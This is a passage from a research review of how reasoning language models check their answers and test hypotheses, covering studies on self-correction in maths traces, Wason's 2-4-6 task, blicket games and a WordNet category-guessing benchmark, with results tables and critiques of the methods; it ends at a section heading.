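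The models corrected many of their errors on problems they could usually solve, but almost none on problems at the edge of their ability. A lack of ability would produce this pattern, but a general reluctance to give up a first answer would not obviously do so.

Some of the repairs on Math500 may be marking errors. If the marking model mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, the trace appears to start wrong and then recover. There are so few real errors on Math500 that a few such mistakes would matter. But another of Kang and colleagues' experiments suggests that many of the repairs are real. When they forced Qwen3-8B to stop at its first candidate answer, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%. That 3.0-point loss is more than half of the 5.2 points that the marking implies.

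*FoE* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the first solution in a trace is the best and that errors build up as reasoning gets longer. Kang and colleagues' figures do not support stopping at the first solution, since all eight models were more accurate on average at the end of the trace than at their first candidate answer.

Survival still doesn't distinguish a model that never doubts its wrong answer from one that doubts it but fails to find a better one. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often a model repeats its last answer when that answer was wrong. A high repeat rate on problems the model can solve on other attempts would be much better evidence of confirmation bias than the share of confirmatory reflections.

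### Checks made along the way

Kang and colleagues coded each trace only from its first candidate answer onwards, so they missed any errors the model fixed before that point. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to map how the steps of 1,260 traces in mathematics, science and argumentation depend on, check or contradict one another. The traces averaged 19.1 checks of individual steps and 6.1 checks of a whole answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct.

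Lee and colleagues also compared reasoning models' comments on their own steps with whether those steps were correct. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that the models approved were correct, compared with 66.2% of those they were unsure about and 45.6% of those they doubted. The models' doubts therefore carry some information, although more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

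A model can recover from an error without noticing it. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) cut solutions off just after a mistake and had Qwen3 models of three sizes continue them. The models reached a valid solution in 48.5 to 66% of attempts. When asked in a separate test whether a partial solution was correct so far, the same models flagged only 13 to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with a full worked solution for comparison. They seem to get past many errors by solving the problem again.

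*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 85 to 95% of checks of intermediate results were confirmatory, close to Kang and colleagues' figure. Of 1,000 reflective steps, a human annotator labelled 428 as confirmatory checks, 54 as corrective checks and 518 as changes of strategy. But the labelling instructions used the same label for a check that passes a correct result and a check that misses a real error, so these counts cannot separate good checking from bad either.

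The share also depends on the unit of counting. Long and colleagues later collected about 10,000 whole episodes of checking, with the surrounding text, and labelled about 30% as having found or fixed an error. That is well above 5 to 15%, although the episodes came from different problems and the researchers had discarded unclear cases.

Interventions better show how much the checks help. Long and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that no check was needed whenever one of three models began a check. Traces became 11 to 13% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the checks had helped somewhat. When they blocked only the checks that resembled earlier ones that had found nothing, accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

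Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that affirm what came before. They do not report how common these reflections are overall, and their automatic classifier was right only 80.6% of the time. They found that models tend to begin these reflections with a low-probability word. When they prevented five models from writing "wait" if its probability fell below a cut-off chosen separately for each model, output shortened by 8.4 to 18.7% and accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points. Much of this checking therefore wastes compute, which is a less serious problem than causing wrong answers.

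### Training on more confirmation

To find out what student models learn from re-checking, Kang and colleagues took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace by cutting it after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then had the model that wrote it finish each version with a final answer. All six versions reach the right answer, so the longer ones differ only in having up to five extra rounds of confirming it.

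The researchers made each version the same size, 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest traces had 6,754 problems and the one with the longest had 3,405. They fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version. The table shows how much better the fine-tuned models did on average with six candidates per trace than with one.

| Traces written by | Total gain | From better first answers | From re-checking |
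|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 points | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Students trained on the Qwen3-8B traces wrote 5,636 more tokens after their first answer, while the work before it stayed about the same length, so the habit of re-checking at length did transfer. It did not make the students less accurate. There is also no sign that it made them worse at repairing errors, since re-checking contributed slightly more even though there were fewer wrong first answers to repair.

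It is unclear why confirming an answer should improve the first attempt. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the student several ways to solve a problem. Yu and colleagues similarly found that transformers with only 1 to 16 million parameters learned multiplication and Sudoku better when they also learned to verify steps. But their training data included wrong steps labelled as wrong, whereas Kang and colleagues' traces contained repeated confirmations of right answers. Comparing those traces with equally long ones that contain no re-checking would help show whether the improvement comes from the checking or only from the extra reasoning per problem.

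### Training on more corrections

The next experiment varied the kind of reflection instead of the amount. Kang and colleagues had two Qwen3-8B traces for each of about 6,000 problems, one with at least one correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets in which the share of problems with a corrective trace ranged from 0 to 100%. In the table, "repair" is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

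| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama: repair | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: repair | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither model shows a trend. Students trained only on confirmation corrected their errors as often as students trained on a correction for every problem. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that confirmatory traces teach a model to keep wrong answers.

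But the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A corrective trace may contain one correction followed by several confirmations, so the training sets differed less than you would expect from their labels. The students got more than half of the problems wrong, and many of those were probably too hard for them however carefully they checked. A student that learned to doubt its answer but then found another wrong one would show no improvement in the repair column. Kang and colleagues did not report how often each student repeated the same wrong answer, which would show a change in bias most clearly.

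Confirmatory examples did change behaviour in a different set-up. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to attempt each problem in MATH twice, with an instruction between attempts to correct any error. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

| Training pairs | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
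| Wrong answer, then right answer | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answer, then right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

After the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, no answer changed between right and wrong. This is a very strong form of transfer, yet the model's second attempts were the most accurate of the three. The untrained model had changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected, so leaving answers alone was an improvement, even though the 45% of answers that were wrong stayed wrong.

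### Before and after reinforcement learning

In two models studied by Kang and colleagues, nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on checkable answers came from better first answers rather than from re-checking, even though this training penalises trust in a wrong answer. They compared each model with the version from which its reinforcement learning had started. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of re-checking by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. The share of wrong first answers that were repaired must have risen a little, since re-checking contributed slightly more with fewer of them left to repair.

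d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, reached a similar result with more than a million traces from hundreds of points during training. Changes of approach in the middle of a trace were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. However, when the researchers triggered a change of approach at moments when the model was very uncertain, accuracy did improve reliably. The ability to benefit from reconsidering was there, but the models did not use it at the right moments.

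A different reward can teach a model to improve its answers by re-checking them. Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for improving between the first attempt and the second, and limited how far the first attempts could drift early in training. On MATH, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 points better than it was for the model before this training. The small effect in Kang and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from rewarding only the final answer, since a model can increase that reward just as well by getting more first answers right.

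### Larger students and other tasks

Kang and colleagues counted reflections in models of up to 685 billion parameters, but fine-tuned only student models of 7 and 8 billion. The results on Math500 suggest that a stronger student would make more errors that it can repair, and it might learn more from seeing how another model repairs them. The newer evidence does not yet test this, because the Qwen3 models that Qiu and Agarwal trained on verified corrections in 2026 had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models learned to predict the corrections but became no better at recovering from errors when they wrote on their own.

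Model size may not be the main obstacle. Kang and colleagues' student models were trained on Qwen3-8B's mistakes but then had to correct their own, which may have been different. Kumar and colleagues saw the effect of such a mismatch during fine-tuning, when their model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from before training but worse at correcting the answers it now gave. The null result also doesn't hold for all small models, since Tsui reduced failures to correct errors by 76% by fine-tuning on traces that contain mistakes and recoveries.

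Extending the result beyond mathematics is riskier. A model that re-checks a calculation uses the same knowledge that produced it, so it may keep a wrong answer simply because it has no new information. In a rule-discovery game or a laboratory, a test returns a result that the model did not write. If the model keeps its hypothesis after such a result contradicts it, a lack of new information can't explain why.

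## The 2-4-6 task given to language models, and training them on better tests

In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave eight language models a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task. They then fine-tuned two of the models on traces written under an instruction to test differently, to see whether the new way of testing would persist.

### Choosing tests and interpreting answers

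A model can do well at this kind of game by choosing informative tests or by making good use of the answers it gets. An older benchmark, *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), separated these two skills. It had 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model started without an example and could try up to 30 triples before making its only guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 20 models, identifying 14 rules. Some models wasted many of their tests. DeepSeek-V2.5 tried about 27 triples per rule, but about 10 repeated earlier ones, whose answers could not change.

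The researchers then gave each model the triples that another model had tried, with the answers but without the reasoning, and asked it to guess the rule. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it. It found 13 rules when it chose its own triples, but 19 when it used triples chosen by a version of GPT-4o that had found only 11 itself.

Banatt and colleagues described confirmation bias as a common reason for failure, but they did not count how often it occurred.

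### The game and the measure

In the game that Jhaveri and colleagues designed, the model sees one triple that fits a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then tests a triple of its own, is told whether it fits, and guesses again. The game lasts for 45 guesses and 45 tests, even if the model guesses correctly earlier, and the model is never told whether a guess is right. A second language model compares the guesses with the rule, and the game counts as solved if any of the 45 was correct. This standard is lenient, because the model can guess the right rule and abandon it on the next turn.

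The 80 test games use 16 rules in four sets of four. Each starting triple fits all four rules in its set. For example, (−9, 55, −71) fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The researchers chose five starting triples for each set and used each triple in four games, with a different rule as the target each time.

To compute the I:C ratio, the researchers had a coding model turn each guess into a short Python function, which they ran on the next triple. For example, if the guess is that both gaps are positive and the second is larger, 1-2-4 is compatible and 1-3-5 is incompatible. They added up the tests from all the games, counting tests in solved games only up to the first right guess.

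Here the ratio is the number of negative tests divided by the number of positive tests, so a ratio of 0.15 means that 13% of tests were negative. Wason's ratios are on a different scale because he compared each reason with every later triple. Jhaveri and colleagues treat a low ratio as confirmation bias, but by Klayman and Ha's argument it only shows a preference for positive tests. Positive tests are the only ones that can expose a guess of "all odd" when the target is "all end in 1", though they cannot expose a guess of "all prime" when the target is "contains a prime".

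The ratio also rests on the assumption that the model's last guess is still its hypothesis when it picks the next triple. To check this, the researchers took 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B and, for each one, had the model guess ten more times from the same point in the game. The new guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time. A model that reasons at length before a test may also change its hypothesis, and a positive test of the new hypothesis could then be counted as a negative test of the old one.

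### What the models did

Three of the eight models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can run with or without a reasoning trace, so there are eleven sets of results. The table gives the share of games solved, with the I:C ratio in brackets. The "opposites" and "two rules" columns show the effect of two prompts borrowed from experiments on people.

| Model | Plain prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
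| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| *With reasoning* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
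| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Llama-70B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

With the plain prompt, every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Testing did not help GPT-4o solve any games. It solved nine, and in each one its first guess, made before any test, was right.

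Jhaveri and colleagues found that higher ratios went with higher success, both among runs with reasoning and among runs without it. But the relation doesn't hold across the two groups. Qwen3-14B without reasoning had a higher ratio than Gemini 2.5 Pro but solved less than a third as many games. The relation doesn't always hold within a single model either. With reasoning and the plain prompt, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B used a smaller share of negative tests in the games they solved than in those they failed, while the other four models used a larger share.

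### Does reasoning make models test less severely?

Four pairs of results come closest to showing how reasoning traces affect hypothesis testing. Three pairs compare the same Qwen3 model with reasoning off and on. The fourth compares Llama-3.3-70B with a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. The last two columns show counts out of 80 games played with the plain prompt.

| Model | Negative tests | Right at first guess | Right only after testing |
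|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26% | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 13% | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 42% | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 16% | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33% | 18 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 12% | 12 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 4 | 13 |
| Llama-70B, fine-tuned on R1 traces | 24% | 6 | 22 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models ran far fewer negative tests, as one would expect if reasoning traces encourage confirmation, but they also found many more rules through testing. The two larger models found more rules overall even though their first guesses were worse. Fine-tuning Llama on R1's traces barely changed its share of negative tests, while the number of rules it found through testing rose from 13 to 22.

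None of these pairs isolates the effect of training on traces. The Qwen3 models have the same weights in both modes, so those pairs compare writing out reasoning with not writing it out. The two Llama models differ in training, but they also differ in how much they write, with the original averaging about 14 tokens per turn and the fine-tuned version 958. The study didn't run the original Llama with reasoning before each move or the fine-tuned version with direct answers, either of which would help separate the two effects.

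The ratio may also have fallen because the model made fewer negative tests by mistake. A model that writes a triple in seven or eight tokens has no room to work out whether the triple fits its guess. If it guesses "all prime" and then tries a triple containing 91, which is 7 × 13, the mistake counts as a negative test. Reasoning would prevent such mistakes and lower the ratio, even if the model deliberately tried triples that don't fit its guess as often as before.

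In a sample of the games, the reasoning models broke the required format and had to try again on 36 to 47% of turns, usually because they gave a rule when the researchers had asked for a triple. Without reasoning, this happened on fewer than 1% of turns. Jhaveri and colleagues found no strong relation between these retries and either success or the ratio, but many of the reasoning models' recorded tests are second attempts.

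### Two prompts from human experiments

The opposites prompt is based on how Branchini, Burro and Bianchi trained people in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023). Jhaveri and colleagues instructed the models to pick one feature of the example, try a triple with the opposite feature, and treat the feature as probably irrelevant if the triple still fits. The two-rules prompt is the DAX/MED task, in which the model must describe both the triples that fit and those that don't.

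Among the six runs with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the opposites prompt and to 57% with the two-rules prompt. The researchers' headline figure of 56% is the average of these two results. Without reasoning, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell from 19% to 13% with the two-rules prompt.

The ratio also rose in the runs with reasoning, but this partly shows that the models followed instructions, since the opposites prompt ends with advice to test triples that contradict their current idea. It is harder to tell whether the extra negative tests caused the extra success.

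Another possible explanation, at least for the two-rules prompt, is that having to describe the triples that don't fit may have led the models to consider signs, much as a descending triple makes people notice that 2-4-6 ascends. The reasoning models' average success rose from 14% to 72% on the three rules about signs, such as "all negative", but only from 31% to 45% on rules about order and from 26% to 38% on rules about odd and even numbers. It fell from 65% to 57% on rules about properties such as being prime. Most of the total gain therefore came from the three sign rules, out of 16 rules in all.

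In a smaller experiment, the models did not have to think of hypotheses themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that all 12 were equally likely. The models had four tests and five guesses in each of 96 games.

| Model | I:C, plain | I:C, opposites | Solved, plain | Solved, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
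| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.92 | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 1.91 | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 2.05 | 77% | 79% |

The list alone had a large effect on testing. Qwen3-32B's ratio was 0.14 in the main game and 1.00 with the list, even though the prompt did not advise it to doubt anything. The games differ in length and other ways, but this suggests that the models ran so few negative tests in the main game partly because they had not generated a rival hypothesis. The opposites prompt then doubled the ratio for the two larger models and hardly changed their success rate. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the small change in success to the easier setting. But the models still failed about a fifth of the games, and four yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish up to 16 rules, so better testing might have helped somewhat.

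The study also has no control prompt for the opposites instruction, such as the properties-only training that Branchini and colleagues gave one group in their 2025 experiment. The results therefore don't show how the models would do with a properties-only prompt, or with one that simply asked for more varied triples.

### Blickets

Developmental psychologists invented the blicket task to study how children work out causes. Some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine, and the player puts objects on the machine to find out which are blickets and how they combine. In an example from *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), two of five objects, A and B, are blickets, and the machine switches on only when both are on it, so it stays off when the player tries A alone.

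The value of a negative test again depends on the hypothesis. A player who wrongly believes that either A or B is enough to turn on the machine can discover the mistake with a positive test, by trying A alone and seeing the machine stay off. A player who wrongly believes that the machine needs both will never see a contradiction by putting A and B on it together. This player needs a negative test, which means trying A alone and expecting the machine to stay off.

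Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 games with four or eight objects and two or three blickets. Depending on the game, turning on the machine took at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. As before, the model alternated guesses and tests, making 45 of each, and had to name both the blickets and the rule. These are the results for the same four pairs with a plain prompt.

| Model | Solved, no reasoning | I:C | Solved, reasoning | I:C |
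|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 0.36 | 32% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 1.00 | 57% | 0.54 |
| Llama-70B (original, then fine-tuned on R1 traces) | 78% | 0.82 | 41% | 0.43 |

The Llama pair is the study's best evidence that training on reasoning traces could do harm. The version fine-tuned on R1's traces had about half the original's ratio and solved about half as many games. But a shortage of negative tests may not be why it solved fewer. An opposites prompt raised the fine-tuned model's ratio from 0.43 to 0.57, but its success rate only from 41% to 43%. QwQ-32B, which also reasons at length, solved 80% of the games with a ratio of 0.89, so the fine-tuned Llama's poor performance is not common to all reasoning models.

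*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compared adults and language models on a similar task and found that choosing their own tests did not consistently help the models. The models also did worse than the best human explorers when the task's machine needed a combination of objects.

### Training on another way of testing

Jhaveri and colleagues next tried to make the effect of the opposites prompt permanent. A teacher model played 1,600 training games with the opposites prompt, each with 45 tests, which gave 72,000 training examples. Each example contains the game so far and the teacher's next test turn, including the reasoning behind it. The researchers then replaced the opposites prompt in the examples with the plain one and fine-tuned the student model on them.

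The student thus learned to write as the teacher had, but without being given the instruction. In the self-distillation that Kim and colleagues studied, the extra information in the teacher's prompt was the solution to the problem. Here it was only advice about method, so the teacher still had to discover the rule.

The researchers left out the guess turns because they wanted to teach exploration rather than rule-guessing. They also kept every test, including those from games the teacher never solved, so the training data did not favour tests that happened to come before a right answer.

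They evaluated the students with the plain prompt on the same 80 games as before, whose rules did not appear in the training games.

| Student | Teacher | Solved | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
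| Qwen3-32B | Itself, opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

After fine-tuning on traces, all three students with an opposites teacher ran significantly more negative tests, which is good evidence for transfer. Kang and colleagues found no such effect when they varied the share of corrective traces in mathematics, but they measured how often students repaired their errors, which also depends on ability. The I:C ratio measures the students' choices more directly.

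It is less clear that the new way of testing caused the extra success. When Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B with a plain prompt, its success doubled, but its share of negative tests changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. So a student can improve a great deal by copying a stronger model's test turns even if this share stays about the same.

The comparison between the two sets of Qwen3-32B traces is the most informative, because the student, the teacher model and the number of examples are the same. The student's success rate was 59% after training on the opposites traces and 44% after training on the plain ones. However, Qwen3-32B wrote about 40% more tokens per turn with the opposites prompt in the test games. If its training traces were also longer, the student may have benefited from learning to reason for longer.

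The students may also have learned what kinds of rule to expect. Several of the new rules closely resemble the training rules. "All end with 6" became "all end with 1", "ascending" became "descending", and "at least one even" became "at least one odd". The teacher's reasoning on a test turn can mention rules that might fit, so the student could learn which rules are likely without training on a guess.

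These experiments do not test whether training on confirmatory traces makes a model more confirmatory. With the plain prompt, the ratio was 0.14 for the teacher, Qwen3-32B, and already 0.15 for the student, Qwen3-8B, so the teacher was only about as confirmatory as the student. A direct test would need a teacher that runs clearly fewer negative tests than its student.

### Transfer to blickets and mathematics

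Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the blicket task to the students that had trained only on number games, again with a plain prompt. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% and its ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88, both statistically significant changes. Without this training, but with an opposites prompt written for the blicket task, it did even better, at 86% and 1.31.

Qwen3-8B, the smaller student, went from 32% to 34% when trained on its own opposites traces and to 38% with the larger opposites teacher, but neither gain was significant. Its ratio rose to 0.51 with the larger opposites teacher and to 0.53 with the plain one, so the opposites traces had no visible advantage in changing how it tested blickets. A plain-prompt control would matter most for the Qwen3-32B student, but the researchers did not train one.

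The mathematics experiment used difficult competition problems. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked it to review its working and try again, up to five times. The table gives the share of problems solved by the last attempt, before and after the model trained on its own opposites traces.

| Model | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% to 60% | 30% to 40% |
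| Qwen3-32B | 73% to 80% | 52% to 54% |

Both gains were significant for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.04), but neither was for Qwen3-32B. This is odd because only the larger model improved in the blicket results. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B had less room to improve in mathematics, but it still failed to solve almost half of the BeyondAIME problems.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 33% to 60% is a net gain of eight problems. The prompt's instruction to keep the working concise may also have lowered the original model's score. General improvement in mathematics does not seem to explain the gain, since Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell from 91.9% to 89.9% after the same training.

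But under the retry procedure, a student model would score higher if it had merely learned to try something different each time, as well as if it had learned to check its answers better. The researchers tell the model when it is wrong, so it doesn't have to detect its own error, and they count a problem as solved if any of six answers is right. Knowing how often each model repeated the same wrong answer would help connect the result to confirmation bias.

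### Controls for a learned testing habit

The simplest missing control is a student trained on its own plain-prompt test turns. It would get the same 72,000 rounds of practice with the format and the same exposure to related rules, but no advice about opposites. If this student improved as much as the one trained on opposites traces, better testing could not explain the gain.

To separate the effect of testing from the effects of length and variety, the researchers could instruct a teacher to try triples unlike its earlier ones, without mentioning features or hypotheses, and match its traces to the opposites traces for length. Students trained on the opposites traces should still do better than students trained on these traces if they have learned to choose triples that test a hypothesis.

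The swap that Banatt and colleagues used would show whether training improved a student's tests or only its guesses. A model without that training would be given the triples the student tried before and after training, along with their answers. If the model finds more rules with the later triples, the student has learned to collect better evidence. Giving the trained students the list of 12 possible rules would also help separate the two, because knowing which rules are common would no longer be an advantage.

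A good tester should also stop running negative tests in games where the first guess is usually too broad, such as "all odd" when the rule is "all end in 1". A student that had learned to look for its own mistakes would switch to positive tests there, and its I:C ratio would fall as its success rose. If it had only learned to reverse features, it would waste its tests and might do worse than before training.

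The ratio also doesn't measure how a model responds to a test's result. A model may run many negative tests and still keep its guess when a result contradicts it. Jhaveri and colleagues have released the models' full outputs, so other researchers could count how often each model abandons a guess after a falsifying result and check whether the trained students do so more often.

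## Guessing hidden categories: when a negative test is needed

A low share of negative tests was not always a fault in the number games of Jhaveri and colleagues, but it usually is in the game from *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026). The player looks for a category of things instead of a rule about numbers, and the opening examples lead to a first guess that is too narrow.

The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For each game, the researchers chose a broad category as the hidden rule and drew three examples from a narrower category inside it. If the rule is "animal" and the narrower category is "vertebrate", the player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate). "Vertebrates" is a sensible guess, but every other vertebrate the player tests will also get a "yes". The player can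 learn that the rule is broader only by testing an animal without a backbone, such as a crab.

On each of its 20 turns, the player either guesses the rule or tests three items, stating a hypothesis and a reason for its choice. A wrong guess uses up the turn but has no other penalty. Another copy of the same model, called the oracle, has the rule and answers the player. It should answer "yes" only if all three items fit, so a "no" can mislead a player that tests too many things at once. For example, a crab, an oak and a brick would get a "no" even if the crab fit the rule, and the player might take this as support for "vertebrates".

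### One game

GPT-5.2-Chat played the game below. The hidden rule was "body part", and the opening examples were three sense organs: a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye.

| Turn | Items | Stated hypothesis | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | Specialised sense organs | Positive | Yes |
| 2 | Retina, cochlea, neuron | Structures that detect particular stimuli | Negative | No |
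| 3 | Magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | Organs for senses beyond the usual five | Negative | Yes |
| 4 | *Guesses: sense organs or receptors* | | | *Wrong* |
| 5 | Retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | Sense organs other than the classic human ones | Negative | Yes |
| 6 | Heart, kidney, lung | Structures involved in perception | Negative | Yes |
| 7 | *Guesses: body parts* | | | *Right* |

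The test at turn 6 showed that the hypothesis was wrong, because a heart has nothing to do with perception but still fitted the category. The neuron at turn 2 was also a negative test, but the answer was "no", as the hypothesis predicted.

The model did not always believe the hypotheses it stated. By turn 6, the wrong guess at turn 4 had already ruled out sense organs. The model was looking for a broader category, and it wrote down a hypothesis it had good reason to think false. Bertolazzi and colleagues count this as a negative test, although the model was not trying to refute something it believed.

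### Twelve models

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 12 models on 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. Among the instruction-tuned models, which were used without a long reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with 41%. Small models did poorly even with reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%, fewer than any instruction-tuned model.

Instruction-tuned models used positive tests 66 to 82% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. Across the 12 models, those that used a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less (rank correlation −0.78).

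The pattern also appears within single models. Positive tests made up about 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. The coefficients of the researchers' logistic regression on all 1,200 games imply that an average model wins 88% of games if it runs no positive tests, 47% if half its tests are positive, and 10% if all are.

That regression doesn't show how much a model would gain by changing its tests. "Artifact" (a man-made object) was by far the hardest rule and also drew the most positive tests, but the regression doesn't control for the rule. Lost games also run to the turn limit, whereas GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took 5.6 turns on average, so the lost games include many tests made when the model had no good hypotheses left.

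Wrong answers from the oracle could also cause losses. In human checks, most oracles were right 85 to 95% of the time, and the regression showed no clear effect of oracle errors. But the researchers checked only one test and one guess per game. If an oracle is right 90% of the time and answers ten times per game, about 65% of games will contain an error, so the researchers probably recorded many games as error-free when they weren't.

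### Counting refutations instead of negative tests

Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too, since a player may at times hold a hypothesis that is too broad and needs a positive test. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini label each test with one of Klayman and Ha's five relations between hypothesis and rule. They then calculated the conclusive falsification rate, the share of tests that produced a falsifying result.

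The falsification rate is a fairer measure than the number of negative tests because it counts positive tests that expose an overly broad hypothesis, but not negative tests that get a "no", like the neuron. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, at 59%, and Llama-4-Maverick the lowest, at 18%. The hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns for almost every model, so the two measures nearly agree, with a correlation of −0.94 between the falsification rate and the share of positive tests.

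A player can have a high refutation rate without playing well. A correct hypothesis cannot be refuted, so careful checking before a correct guess lowers the rate. A player can also raise the rate by stating hypotheses that are easy to refute. In the game above, three of the five tests refuted the stated hypothesis, but one of those three, at turn 6, refuted an idea that the model already had reason to reject. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat did, yet GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games.

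### Losing with plenty of negative tests

GPT-5.2-Chat lost a game in which nine of its 14 tests were negative. The rule was "artifact", and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. Testing capacitors and resistors showed that the items did not need coils, and testing gears and pulleys showed that they did not have to be electrical. But the model then guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad.

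On the next turn it proposed that the words had two syllables. It later tested "contains the letter 'o'" with chair, car and computer. The answer was "yes", which refuted the hypothesis, because neither "chair" nor "car" has an "o". The model still guessed that rule on the following turn, stating that all three words contained the letter. It also found that rocks, trees and rivers together did not fit, while desks, sofas and lamps did, but it never guessed "man-made objects". The closest it came was "man-made components of engineered systems".

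Hypotheses about spelling or sound appeared in 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, 84% of those GPT-OSS-120B lost and 98% of those GLM-5 lost. They were significantly rarer in the games these models won, but the difference was not significant for GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B. These hypotheses may be more a symptom of failure than a cause, since a model that has run out of plausible meanings has to try something else, and longer games give it more chances to do so.

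When the stronger models lost, their hypotheses also more often overlapped only partly with the rule, with neither containing the other. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. Sometimes a strong model reached the right category and then abandoned it or ran out of turns before guessing. More negative tests would not obviously fix any of these failures.

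### Why reasoning seems to help here and not on 2-4-6

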